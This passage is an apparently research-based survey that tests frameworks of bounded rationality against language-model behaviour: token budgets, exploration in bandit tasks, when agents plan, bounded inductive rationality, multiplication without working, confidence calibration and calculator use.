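Several recent models were trained with some kind of penalty on token use. According to Sun and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 combines what specialists learned under different length penalties, Kimi K3's training penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget for the problem, and Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, was trained with a per-token penalty and an adjustable effort value. A generous limit does not penalise token use in this way. In *ReasonLab* (2026), raising the limit on reasoning from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens improved accuracy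 by only 0.5 to 2.1 points. At a medium setting, the models used 7% to 20% of the tokens they were allowed, so most of them had nothing to gain from a higher limit.

Restricting one kind of computation can also shift work to another. When Sun and colleagues switched off reasoning in GPT-5.6 Luna, it needed 21.5 steps to finish tasks that had taken 5.4 steps at low effort. The model had to reprocess the growing history at each step, and the total cost was 4.6 times as high.

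A model that learns to limit its tokens on single questions may not learn to divide a shared budget among several. DeepSeek-V4's training included length penalties, yet both versions still worked through Fan and colleagues' exams mostly in order and ignored how many points each question was worth. We should expect this if a model adapts to the constraints it was trained under, because in training, the tokens used on one question probably never reduced the number left for another. Fan and colleagues mention ROI-Reasoning, a method that trains models to solve or skip questions under a shared limit, though still in a fixed order.

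Sun and colleagues tested the newest models in these experiments, but they varied only the effort setting, not the points at stake or the number of questions sharing a budget. Fan and colleagues tested nothing newer than DeepSeek-V4, and Hu and colleagues tested nothing newer than Qwen3-Next. None of the three studies includes GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5. Inkling would be a good subject for the stricter test of predicting answer length from the per-token penalty used in training, because its developers know the penalty they used at each effort value.

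## Agents that explore, plan and face other agents

When an agent acts repeatedly, its choices affect what it finds out, a problem that a forecaster does not have. The simplest model of this is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine. The agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, and each time sees only the payoff of the option it chose.

Suppose machine A pays $1 on 55% of plays, and machine B also pays $1 but every payout rate for it is equally likely. For a single play, A is better, since B pays 50 cents on average. With two plays, starting with B is better. If B pays, its expected payoff rises to 67 cents and the player stays with it. If not, the player switches to A. This plan earns 0.50 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55 = $1.108 on average, compared with $1.10 for playing A twice. Exploring matters much more over many plays. A greedy player, who always takes what looks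 best now, sticks with A and earns 55 cents a play on average, 10 cents less than someone who knew B's true rate. The total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option is called regret.

Working out the best plan backwards, as in the house sale, quickly becomes infeasible as the number of options and plays grows. Posterior sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, is an alternative that needs little computation. The player draws one hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acts as if it were true. In this example, the player draws a payout rate for B and plays B if the rate is above 55%. This happens 45% of the time at first, 70% of the time after B has paid once, and 20% after B has failed once. The player explores less as their beliefs become more certain. The method is not quite optimal, because it may still try B on the last play, when the player can no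 longer use what they learn.

### Are trained networks posterior samplers?

In in-context reinforcement learning, a trained network improves at a new decision task by using the actions and rewards recorded in its input. One way to produce this ability is to train a transformer on records from many bandits, each labelled with the option that was best. By the log-loss argument, the best forecast of the label is the posterior probability that each option is best. Choosing an option at random with those probabilities is exactly posterior sampling.

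*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests two consequences of this prediction. The first is that a posterior sampler's choice probabilities can depend only on summary totals, which in the simpler bandits are the number of times it has tried each option and the total reward from that option. The researchers checked whether these probabilities changed when they sorted each record by reward, or replaced an option's rewards with values close to their average that had the same total. The second is the martingale property, which in the example means that the 45% chance of playing B is the average of the 70% and 20% chances that would follow a win and a loss.

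The martingale test requires a network that can continue a record by itself, but the standard design predicts only actions, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ learns to predict the best option and its reward. GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in records produced by a good player, such as a posterior sampler.

They ran the tests on bandits with bell-curve payoffs, win-or-lose payoffs, and payoffs that depend on known features of each option. All three designs failed every test of the summary totals. DPT′ also failed every martingale test, and GDPT failed 78 of 80.

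DPT′'s martingale failures are weak evidence, because a perfectly trained DPT′ should fail too. It learns the rewards an option gives when it is the best one. In the example, B wins 77.5% of the time if it is better than A, so if DPT′ continued a record with a play of B, the record would contain too many wins. The chance of choosing B would drift from 45% to 59%. GDPT learns from ordinary rewards, so its failures are stronger evidence.

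The p-values are often below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but they don't measure how far the networks are from being Bayesian. With 5,000 samples, a test can easily detect an average shift of 0.1 percentage points if individual shifts vary by about one point. On bell-curve bandits, GDPT's regret closely followed that of a true posterior sampler. The failures don't come mainly from sensitivity to order. When Chen and colleagues redesigned the network so that order could not affect it, it passed the sorting test but still failed the others. Computational Bayesianism therefore predicts these networks' performance better than it predicts which option they will choose after a given record, much as it did for language models and coin flips.

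### Language models explore badly

Language models don't usually train on bandits, and they play them differently. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 ten options to choose from on each of 50 plays. The 2B model tried 40% of the options on average, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. When the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. Most stopped trying new options after about ten plays.

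Low coverage is not always a mistake. With 20 options, the largest models tried only 45% of them. Yet after 50 plays, the 9B and 27B models had lower regret than the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), which Schmied and colleagues treat as optimal. UCB picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, so it tries all 20 first, which uses 40% of its plays. Schmied and colleagues call the result an artefact of the short game, but the best program for a 50-play game would take the game's length into account, and UCB's guarantees are for long games.

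The models' failure to follow their own calculations is better evidence of a fault. The researchers told the 27B model to write out UCB, calculate the estimates and act on them. It identified the right option in 87% of cases. In those cases it chose that option only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction) it chose the best of the options it had already tried. When the researchers made sure every option was tried once at the start, the 27B model nearly matched UCB, so it could use evidence well once it had it.

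Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, found the same behavior in models that delegate. GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B each passed arithmetic questions to one of two peers, which were right 60% and 50% of the time. Over 30 runs of 50 questions, the models tended to settle on one peer, often the worse one, within the first few questions and stay with it. Some errors are unavoidable, because even after 25 questions each, the worse peer would have more right answers about a fifth of the time. But compared with always choosing the better peer, an agent that commits to one at random loses 2.5 right answers per run on average, the same as an agent that keeps alternating and learns nothing. In the team tasks that followed, models instructed to balance exploring with exploiting often did worse than picking peers at random.

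Language models can also explore too much. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), the player samples four buttons between 2 and 15 times, then names the one that shows red 90% of the time instead of 50%. Samples earn nothing, and some buttons are unavailable in each round. The best strategy, by exact calculation, is to keep sampling the available button most likely to be the 90% one, which gives a 67.8% success rate. People managed about 61%, as did GPT-5 mini, the best of the models. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 sampled almost at random, which in this task is too much exploration.

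Guiomar and colleagues separated poor sampling from poor use of the samples by calculating how often a perfect reasoner would have succeeded with the same evidence. Across eight models, extended reasoning cut the loss from poor inference by 10.9 percentage points but the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0. Several models matched people at inference, but every model sampled worse than people did. Too little reasoning doesn't explain the poor sampling. In GPT-OSS-20B, the model they checked, a sampling choice used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens and the final answer used 2,000 to 5,000.

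Computational Bayesianism explains one part of this behaviour. If a log shows the same button pressed 90 times, a good text predictor will predict that button again, whether or not pressing it is rewarded. Gemma 2 2B chose the most frequent option in such logs 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27B model. The theory gives no reason to expect a text predictor to explore well, because minimising log loss leads to posterior sampling only if the labels are the best actions.

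Resource-rational analysis could explain greedy choices as a way to save effort, but that explanation fails for the 27B model, which had already done the UCB calculation and then didn't use the result. Bounded optimality gives the clearest assessment. After Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B model on 32,000 records of UCB at play, its regret became comparable to UCB's, so the same machine can run a much better program for this task than the one it started with. Reinforcement learning on rewards alone achieved only part of that improvement, raising coverage by 12 percentage points. A bonus for trying new options raised coverage from 50% to 70%.

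### Planning at every step, or now and then

On longer tasks, an agent must decide when to stop and think. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026) applies the value of computation to this decision, counting tokens, delay and instability (the harm from constantly changing course) as drawbacks of writing a new plan.

They tested this mainly in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. A 70B Llama model played without extra training. They also trained an 8B Llama model by reinforcement learning, sometimes after it had imitated 1,024 games played by the 70B model.

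| Agent | When it plans | Reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no extra training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B, imitation then reinforcement learning | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
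| 8B, imitation then reinforcement learning | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The 70B model did best with occasional planning. Token use can't explain why planning at every step was worse, because the reward in the table doesn't include a penalty for tokens. An ideal reasoner that can keep its old plan can't do worse on average by considering a new one. The model apparently could not disregard its bad plans. In a second task, which involved finding a route through a partly hidden graph, the agent that always planned doubled back the most. The differences in Crafter are small, and an intermediate planning frequency is not always best. On the graph task, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with no plan or only one at the start.

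Whether planning is worthwhile also depends on how much reward one would give up to save tokens. For the 70B model, planning every four steps added 0.036 to the reward and used about 11,000 tokens, so it is worthwhile only if saving 1,000 tokens is worth less than 0.0033 of reward. For the 8B model with both kinds of training, planning added 0.089 and used 836 tokens, so it remains worthwhile up to a value 32 times as high. In separate runs with a penalty on planning tokens, agents planned less often and more briefly, which is the direction resource-rational analysis predicts, and their scores hardly changed.

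Of the two 8B agents trained only with reinforcement learning, one could plan and the other could not. Under bounded optimality, the best program for the planning agent must be at least as good as the best program for the other, because an agent that can plan can also choose never to. Yet the planning agent scored 0.210 and the other scored 0.274. As with parity, a better program existed, but training did not find it. Imitating games that contained plans first gave training a much better starting point.

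### An agent that decides what to work on

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built an agent at Meta that treats choosing what to do next as a separate task. A controller directs workers, which are single model calls or coding agents. In each cycle it assesses what the run has established, proposes next steps, judges which is worth its share of the remaining budget, and sends each worker its task with the earlier results it needs. It rewrites a short summary each cycle and stores the full results. The model makes the budget judgement in words, without calculating a value of computation.

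Its main competitor, direct control, used the same workers and the same limit on model calls but chose each action in a single call that included the whole history. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, agents rebuild 200 programs, using each program's documentation and a copy they can run but not read. With GPT-5.5 and 1,200 calls, the new agent passed 71.5% of the hidden tests, compared with 63.7% for direct control and 58.0% for OpenAI's Codex. With Claude Opus 4.8, it passed 67.2%, compared with 65.3% for direct control and 65.5% for Claude Code. The new agent scored higher than direct control in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, though in one case by only 0.4 points.

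The agents had equal call limits, but with GPT-5.5, direct control stopped after about 18% of its calls, while the new agent used at least 89%. The new agent's extra 7.8 points therefore took at least 850 more calls, or roughly 110 per point. Whether the gain justifies the extra calls depends on how much a call is worth, and the agents were told only how many calls they could make. If unused calls are worth nothing, direct control made a mistake by stopping at 18%, since further work could have raised its score.

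The ranking can reverse at smaller call limits. With 400 calls, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with the new agent and 62.7% with direct control. This resembles the earlier quiz, where counting the questions took more time than it could save. A bounded-optimal agent would have to at least match direct control at 400 calls and the new agent at 1,200, and neither design does both.

It is also unclear which part of the design helps, because Dahal and colleagues changed the stages, the summary and the storage together. The assessment stage is a plausible candidate. On olympiad proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the controller's verdicts ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 88% of the time, compared with 55% for the workers' own confidence. But the new agent did worse than direct control on chess problems, and a first look at the runs suggested that extra checking had cast doubt on correct answers.

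### Hypotheses that must keep their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, carry the central idea of logical induction over from probabilities to choices. Their agent faces an endless series of decision problems. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward (between 0 and 1) and then receives the actual reward. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

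- **No overestimation.** The average of its estimates minus its rewards is at most 0 in the limit.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its advice, and the hypothesis's record, Σ(reward − promise) over the tests, must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure reward x, which varies from round to round, or bet on a far-off binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. One hypothesis always recommends taking x and promises x. Its promise is always kept, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, following this hypothesis in tests earns 0.5 on average, so its record rises and the agent's estimate must eventually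 be at least 0.49. The same holds for 0.499 and any other promise below 0.5. To avoid overestimating, the agent must earn that much, which it can do only by betting when x is below 0.5 and taking x when it is above, on all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

Such agents exist and need only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses they cover. Oesterheld and colleagues construct one that holds an auction among its hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The winner makes the choice, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even one that has no wealth left is eventually tested again.

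The theory also covers choices that depend on a prediction of the agent itself. For example, an agent may have to choose between a sure 0.5 and an alternative that pays 1 only if the agent's program would choose the sure 0.5. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own choice faces a contradiction, because whichever option it takes, the other is worth more. An inductive agent finds that the alternative pays nothing whenever the agent chooses it, and learns to take the 0.5.

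Games raise the same difficulty, because each player is trying to predict the other. Suppose two agents get 0.6 each if both cooperate and 0.2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0. Each agent can guarantee itself at least 0.2 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that each agent's average reward will in the limit be at least this guaranteed amount, and that two such agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both of them more. Steady cooperation is one such pattern, and it can last if, whenever one agent tests defection, the other defects too, so that defection keeps earning only 0.2, less than promised. The agents can also settle into mostly defecting, so the theorem doesn't predict that they will cooperate.

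The guarantees do not apply to any finite stretch of play. In one example from Oesterheld and colleagues, hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n. Suppose the first hypothesis reliably earns 0.5 and the tenth would reliably earn 0.9. The tenth can't outbid the first until its allowances add up to more than 0.5, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) also satisfies the theory and shortens the wait to about 660 rounds, but by then the agent could have overestimated its rewards by up to 0.12 a round on average. The theory gives no rule for choosing between the two allowances. It also covers only the reward of the present round, so it does not describe an agent that gathers wood now to build a tool later.

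Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the theory can help build better systems, and no one seems to have published a test of a trained agent against it. Such a test would need a finite version of the criterion. For example, a researcher could fix a list of simple hypotheses, such as "choose option 7 and expect 0.9", and count how often an agent rejects one without testing it. Gemma 2 27B, which left about a third of ten options untried, would do badly on such a test, but the count would have to allow for the length of the game.

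## One task under all four frameworks: multiplying without working

Multiplication is a useful test of the four frameworks because each implies something definite about it and the answers are easy to check. Suppose a model must answer 47 × 83 immediately, then with written working, then with a calculator available, and must then repeat all three for 4,817 × 6,293.

Long multiplication produces the answer from right to left. The ones column of 47 × 83 is 7 × 3 = 21, so the last digit is 1 and 2 carries over. The tens column is 4 × 3 + 7 × 8 + 2 = 70, so the next digit is 0 and 7 carries over. The hundreds column is 4 × 8 + 7 = 39, so the answer is 3,901. This takes four single-digit products. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16, and the fourth digit from the right depends on ten of them.

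### Deriving the predictions

A logically omniscient Bayesian assigns probability 1 to the correct answers, 3,901 for the shorter product and 30,313,381 for the longer one. Writing out intermediate steps cannot change these beliefs, so the Bayesian never does it, and never calls a calculator if the call uses any resources. Computational Bayesianism, as a theory of text prediction, gives nearly the same result. If 2% of texts containing "47 × 83 =" continue with a wrong answer, the best forecast assigns the right answer a probability of 98%. That probability is lower for longer numbers only if the people who wrote the texts made more mistakes with them.

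In the long run, a logical inductor agrees with the omniscient Bayesian. Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, so an efficient trader can do it, and the price of each correct product must approach $1. Only a cut-down version, whose traders have too little time to multiply, stays uncertain. Suppose its traders can only round the factors and check last digits. They can tell that 47 × 83 is between 40 × 80 = 3,200 and 50 × 90 = 4,500 and ends in 1, which leaves 130 candidates. A trader that also casts out nines, by comparing remainders after division by 9, can rule out all but 14. The reasoner should spread its belief over the remaining candidates, and its confidence in each recognisable kind of product should match how often it has been right about that kind. Written working should then narrow its beliefs step by step.

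Bounded optimality predicts that the network will run the best program that fits in its layers. If some setting of the weights lets it multiply correctly, it should make no mistakes. Otherwise, it should still get the easy digits right. The last digit needs only one product, and the leading digits of the factors usually give a good estimate of the first digit, so most mistakes should be in the middle digits. If the network can write out its working, it should be able to multiply longer numbers.

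To apply resource-rational analysis, suppose a right answer earns one point. Written working is right 98% of the time and carries a penalty of 0.04 points, while the calculator is always right and carries a penalty of 0.01. Working scores 0.94 on average and the calculator 0.99. The model should answer immediately only if its chance of being right is above 99%, or above 94% if it has no calculator. It should answer short products immediately and call the calculator for long ones. If the calculator carries no penalty, calling it every time is also optimal.

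### Which digits models get right

Small models that multiply without writing out the steps usually get an answer of about the right size. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five such models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from two single-digit numbers to a three-digit number times a four-digit one. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right overall but only 26.5% when both numbers had three digits. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average.

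Its wrong tens digits were correctly odd or even in 92.7% of cases, compared with 44.4% for wrong digits picked at random. Whether the tens digit is odd depends only on the factors' last digits and on whether their tens digits are odd, so it takes little work to find. In the two highest columns, 64% and 85% of wrong digits were off by one, which suggests errors in carrying.

*Large Language Models* (2026) reports a model that gave 299 × 89 as 26,911 instead of 26,611, and 378 × 64 as 24,072 instead of 24,192. Both answers are about the right size, end in the right digit and correctly have an odd tens digit. But both fail when checked by casting out nines, so a trader who knew that method could have bet against them.

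These errors fit a logical inductor whose traders can round numbers and check endings but can't cast out nines. However, that list of traders was inferred from the errors themselves. The odd-or-even pattern was weaker in the other two Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. The theory can accommodate all of these models by changing the traders, so it didn't predict any of their errors.

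A network can add by finding the sum's approximate size and its last digit separately. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, while a parallel path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together, the two paths give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a language model that adds by working with remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in parallel. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three models represent numbers on a helix and use it for addition. The helix also plays a part in multiplication.

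An answer's approximate size and last digit are nearly enough to determine the sum of two short numbers, but not the middle digits of a long product. A bounded-optimal program with few layers might also use parallel shortcuts, so the pattern of digit errors does not favour logical induction over bounded optimality.

### A program that training misses

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network uses the best program it can run. They trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. It wrote the last digit first so that it could carry as it went. It got about 81% of digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. During training, it learned the last two digits and the leading digit first, then the third digit from the right. It never learned the four digits in between, and neither did a 12-layer network.

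Although this model gets only the easy digits right, its two-layer design is large enough to multiply. Bai and colleagues trained another copy on examples that included written working, and removed eight more tokens of working after each pass through the data until none remained. This copy got every test product right without writing any working. Its first layer combines pairs of digits and stores the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieves the results needed for each column.

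A third copy was trained without any working. Alongside each digit, it had to predict the column's total, including the carry. For 47 × 83, those totals are 21, 70 and 39. This copy reached 99% accuracy.

Bounded optimality therefore gives the wrong answer for the ordinary training run, much as it did for parity. The theory was right that the best program depends heavily on the machine. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that 321 parameters are enough for a network that arranges the digit products in a two-dimensional grid.

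Some large models can now multiply two four-digit numbers immediately and almost always get the right answer. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models 1,000 of these problems with reasoning switched off and ten solved examples in the prompt. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% right and GPT-5.5 98.5%, compared with 71.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 33.2% for GPT-5.2. Baherwani and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures, because they could not control how each provider ran its model. They also could not fix the opening words of the two GPT models' answers, which makes it harder to rule out some visible working.

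The low scores are a problem for bounded optimality. If two layers are enough to multiply four-digit numbers, all these models should have room for a program that does it. Yet in Bolton and colleagues' test, Gemma 4 E2B got only 40% of two-digit products right, and those take only four single-digit multiplications each. Das's point that the best agent overall can be second-rate at a single task could reconcile these scores with bounded optimality, but only if someone measured what better multiplication would displace.

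### Does confidence match accuracy?

The logical inductor's confidence should match its record. Bounded optimality predicts this match only if the score rewards honest confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They labelled each training example with GPT-3's accuracy on questions of that type. If GPT-3 got 30% of one type of subtraction question right, they labelled every question of that type 30%.

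The model was trained on addition and subtraction, then tested on other questions. The table gives the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points.

| Source of confidence | Multiplication and division | Questions with several right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the trained model | 19.0 | 16.4 |
| Probability the untrained model gave its answer | 9.4 | 33.7 |
| The same confidence for every answer | 8.5 | 31.1 |

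Lin and colleagues conclude that GPT-3's stated confidence carries over reasonably well to new kinds of question. This is a fair conclusion for questions with several right answers. On multiplication and division, though, a constant forecast, which gives the same confidence for every question, had less than half as large a gap between confidence and accuracy. The constant forecast had an advantage because GPT-3's accuracy on these questions was close to its accuracy in training.

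The labels also fall short of what logical induction requires. As Lin and colleagues point out, 10 × 10 = 100 might get a low confidence label because most two-digit products were hard for GPT-3. A trader who noticed that multiplying by 10 is easy could buy those answers cheaply and profit repeatedly.

Newer tests rarely isolate multiplication, but they suggest that models overstate their confidence unless developers correct it. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models on a hard multiple-choice exam. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the probabilities they assigned to their answer tokens. Those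 probabilities also exceeded the models' accuracy, but by less.

For mathematical questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that about 50 examples were often enough to correct the problem by bringing token probabilities into line with accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning about a mathematics problem. The models lowered their confidence more when their answer was wrong, as they should if reasoning provides evidence. Developers can therefore train models to be calibrated, but logical induction is a poor guide to the confidence a model states without such training.

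### Working or a calculator

Written working makes each step shorter, but steps can still go wrong. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B correctly split 62 × 79 into 558 and 4,340, then added them up to 4,858 instead of 4,898. A resource-rational model would account for such slips when choosing between written working and a calculator.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tested this choice on 4,000 arithmetic problems, including long multiplications. They counted a model as needing the calculator for a problem if the model failed at least one of ten attempts without it. Their counts give these rates of calling the calculator.

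| Model | Called when it needed the calculator | Called when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 31% |

Three of the four models called more often when they needed to, as resource-rational analysis predicts. However, no single cost per call explains any model's results well. A high cost could explain why Llama 3.1 8B made only a quarter of the calls it needed, but at that cost it should also have made almost no unnecessary calls.

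Poor self-knowledge is only part of the reason. Cheng and colleagues could often predict from a model's internal activations whether it needed the calculator. Most of the mismatches arose because the model didn't act on that internal signal. Gemma 2 had a similar fault when it calculated which option to explore and then chose another.

Calling too often may be sensible if each call uses few resources. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a free calculator and asked them to multiply two to seven numbers. GPT-OSS-120B called the calculator on 61% of problems and got nearly all of them right. When a small classifier trained on the model's activations decided when to call, the model used the calculator on only 4% of problems and still got 91% right. The model's own policy therefore used about six extra calls for each extra right answer, which is worthwhile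 if the resources for a call are worth less than about 16% of the value of a right answer.

Other models' choices are harder to justify. On a task of squaring numbers of up to 40 digits, the calculator would have helped Mistral Small 3.1 on 656 of 1,000 problems. The model called the calculator on 54% of those problems and 59% of the rest. Llama 3.2 3B called it on all 1,000 and got none right because it could not use the tool properly. GPT-5.5 often called the calculator for products after reporting that it needed no help.

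In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), models averaged 0.93 tool calls on simple problems and only 0.05 to 0.15 more on complex ones. Models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers called tools more than other models did. If that training rewarded correct answers without penalizing tool calls, resource-rational analysis would predict frequent calls, but not Mistral's pattern.

As with answer length, a known penalty during training would allow a stricter test. If each call loses 0.10 points and a correct answer earns one point, the model should stop calling the tool for products it gets right at least 90% of the time without help. Its measured accuracy at each problem length would then predict where the calls begin, without fitting any parameters.

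### Scoring the predictions

| Framework | Prediction | Result | Fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscient Bayesian | Probability 1 for every product; no use for working or a calculator | Wrong in general, though two large models come close on four-digit products | Yes |
| Logical induction with limited traders | Right size and last digit before the middle digits | Broadly right, but the finer error patterns differ between models | No; someone must choose the traders |
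| Logical induction with limited traders | Confidence matches the record | Wrong for most stated confidence; closer after training or correction | Yes, once someone defines the kinds of question |
| Bounded optimality | No mistakes if the network can run a program that multiplies | Wrong for ordinary training of small networks; nearly right for two large models | Yes, where researchers have found such a program |
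| Resource-rational analysis | More calls where unaided answers are less reliable | Right direction for three of four small models in one test; wrong for Mistral in another | The direction, if calls have a cost; the point at which calls begin requires knowing that cost |
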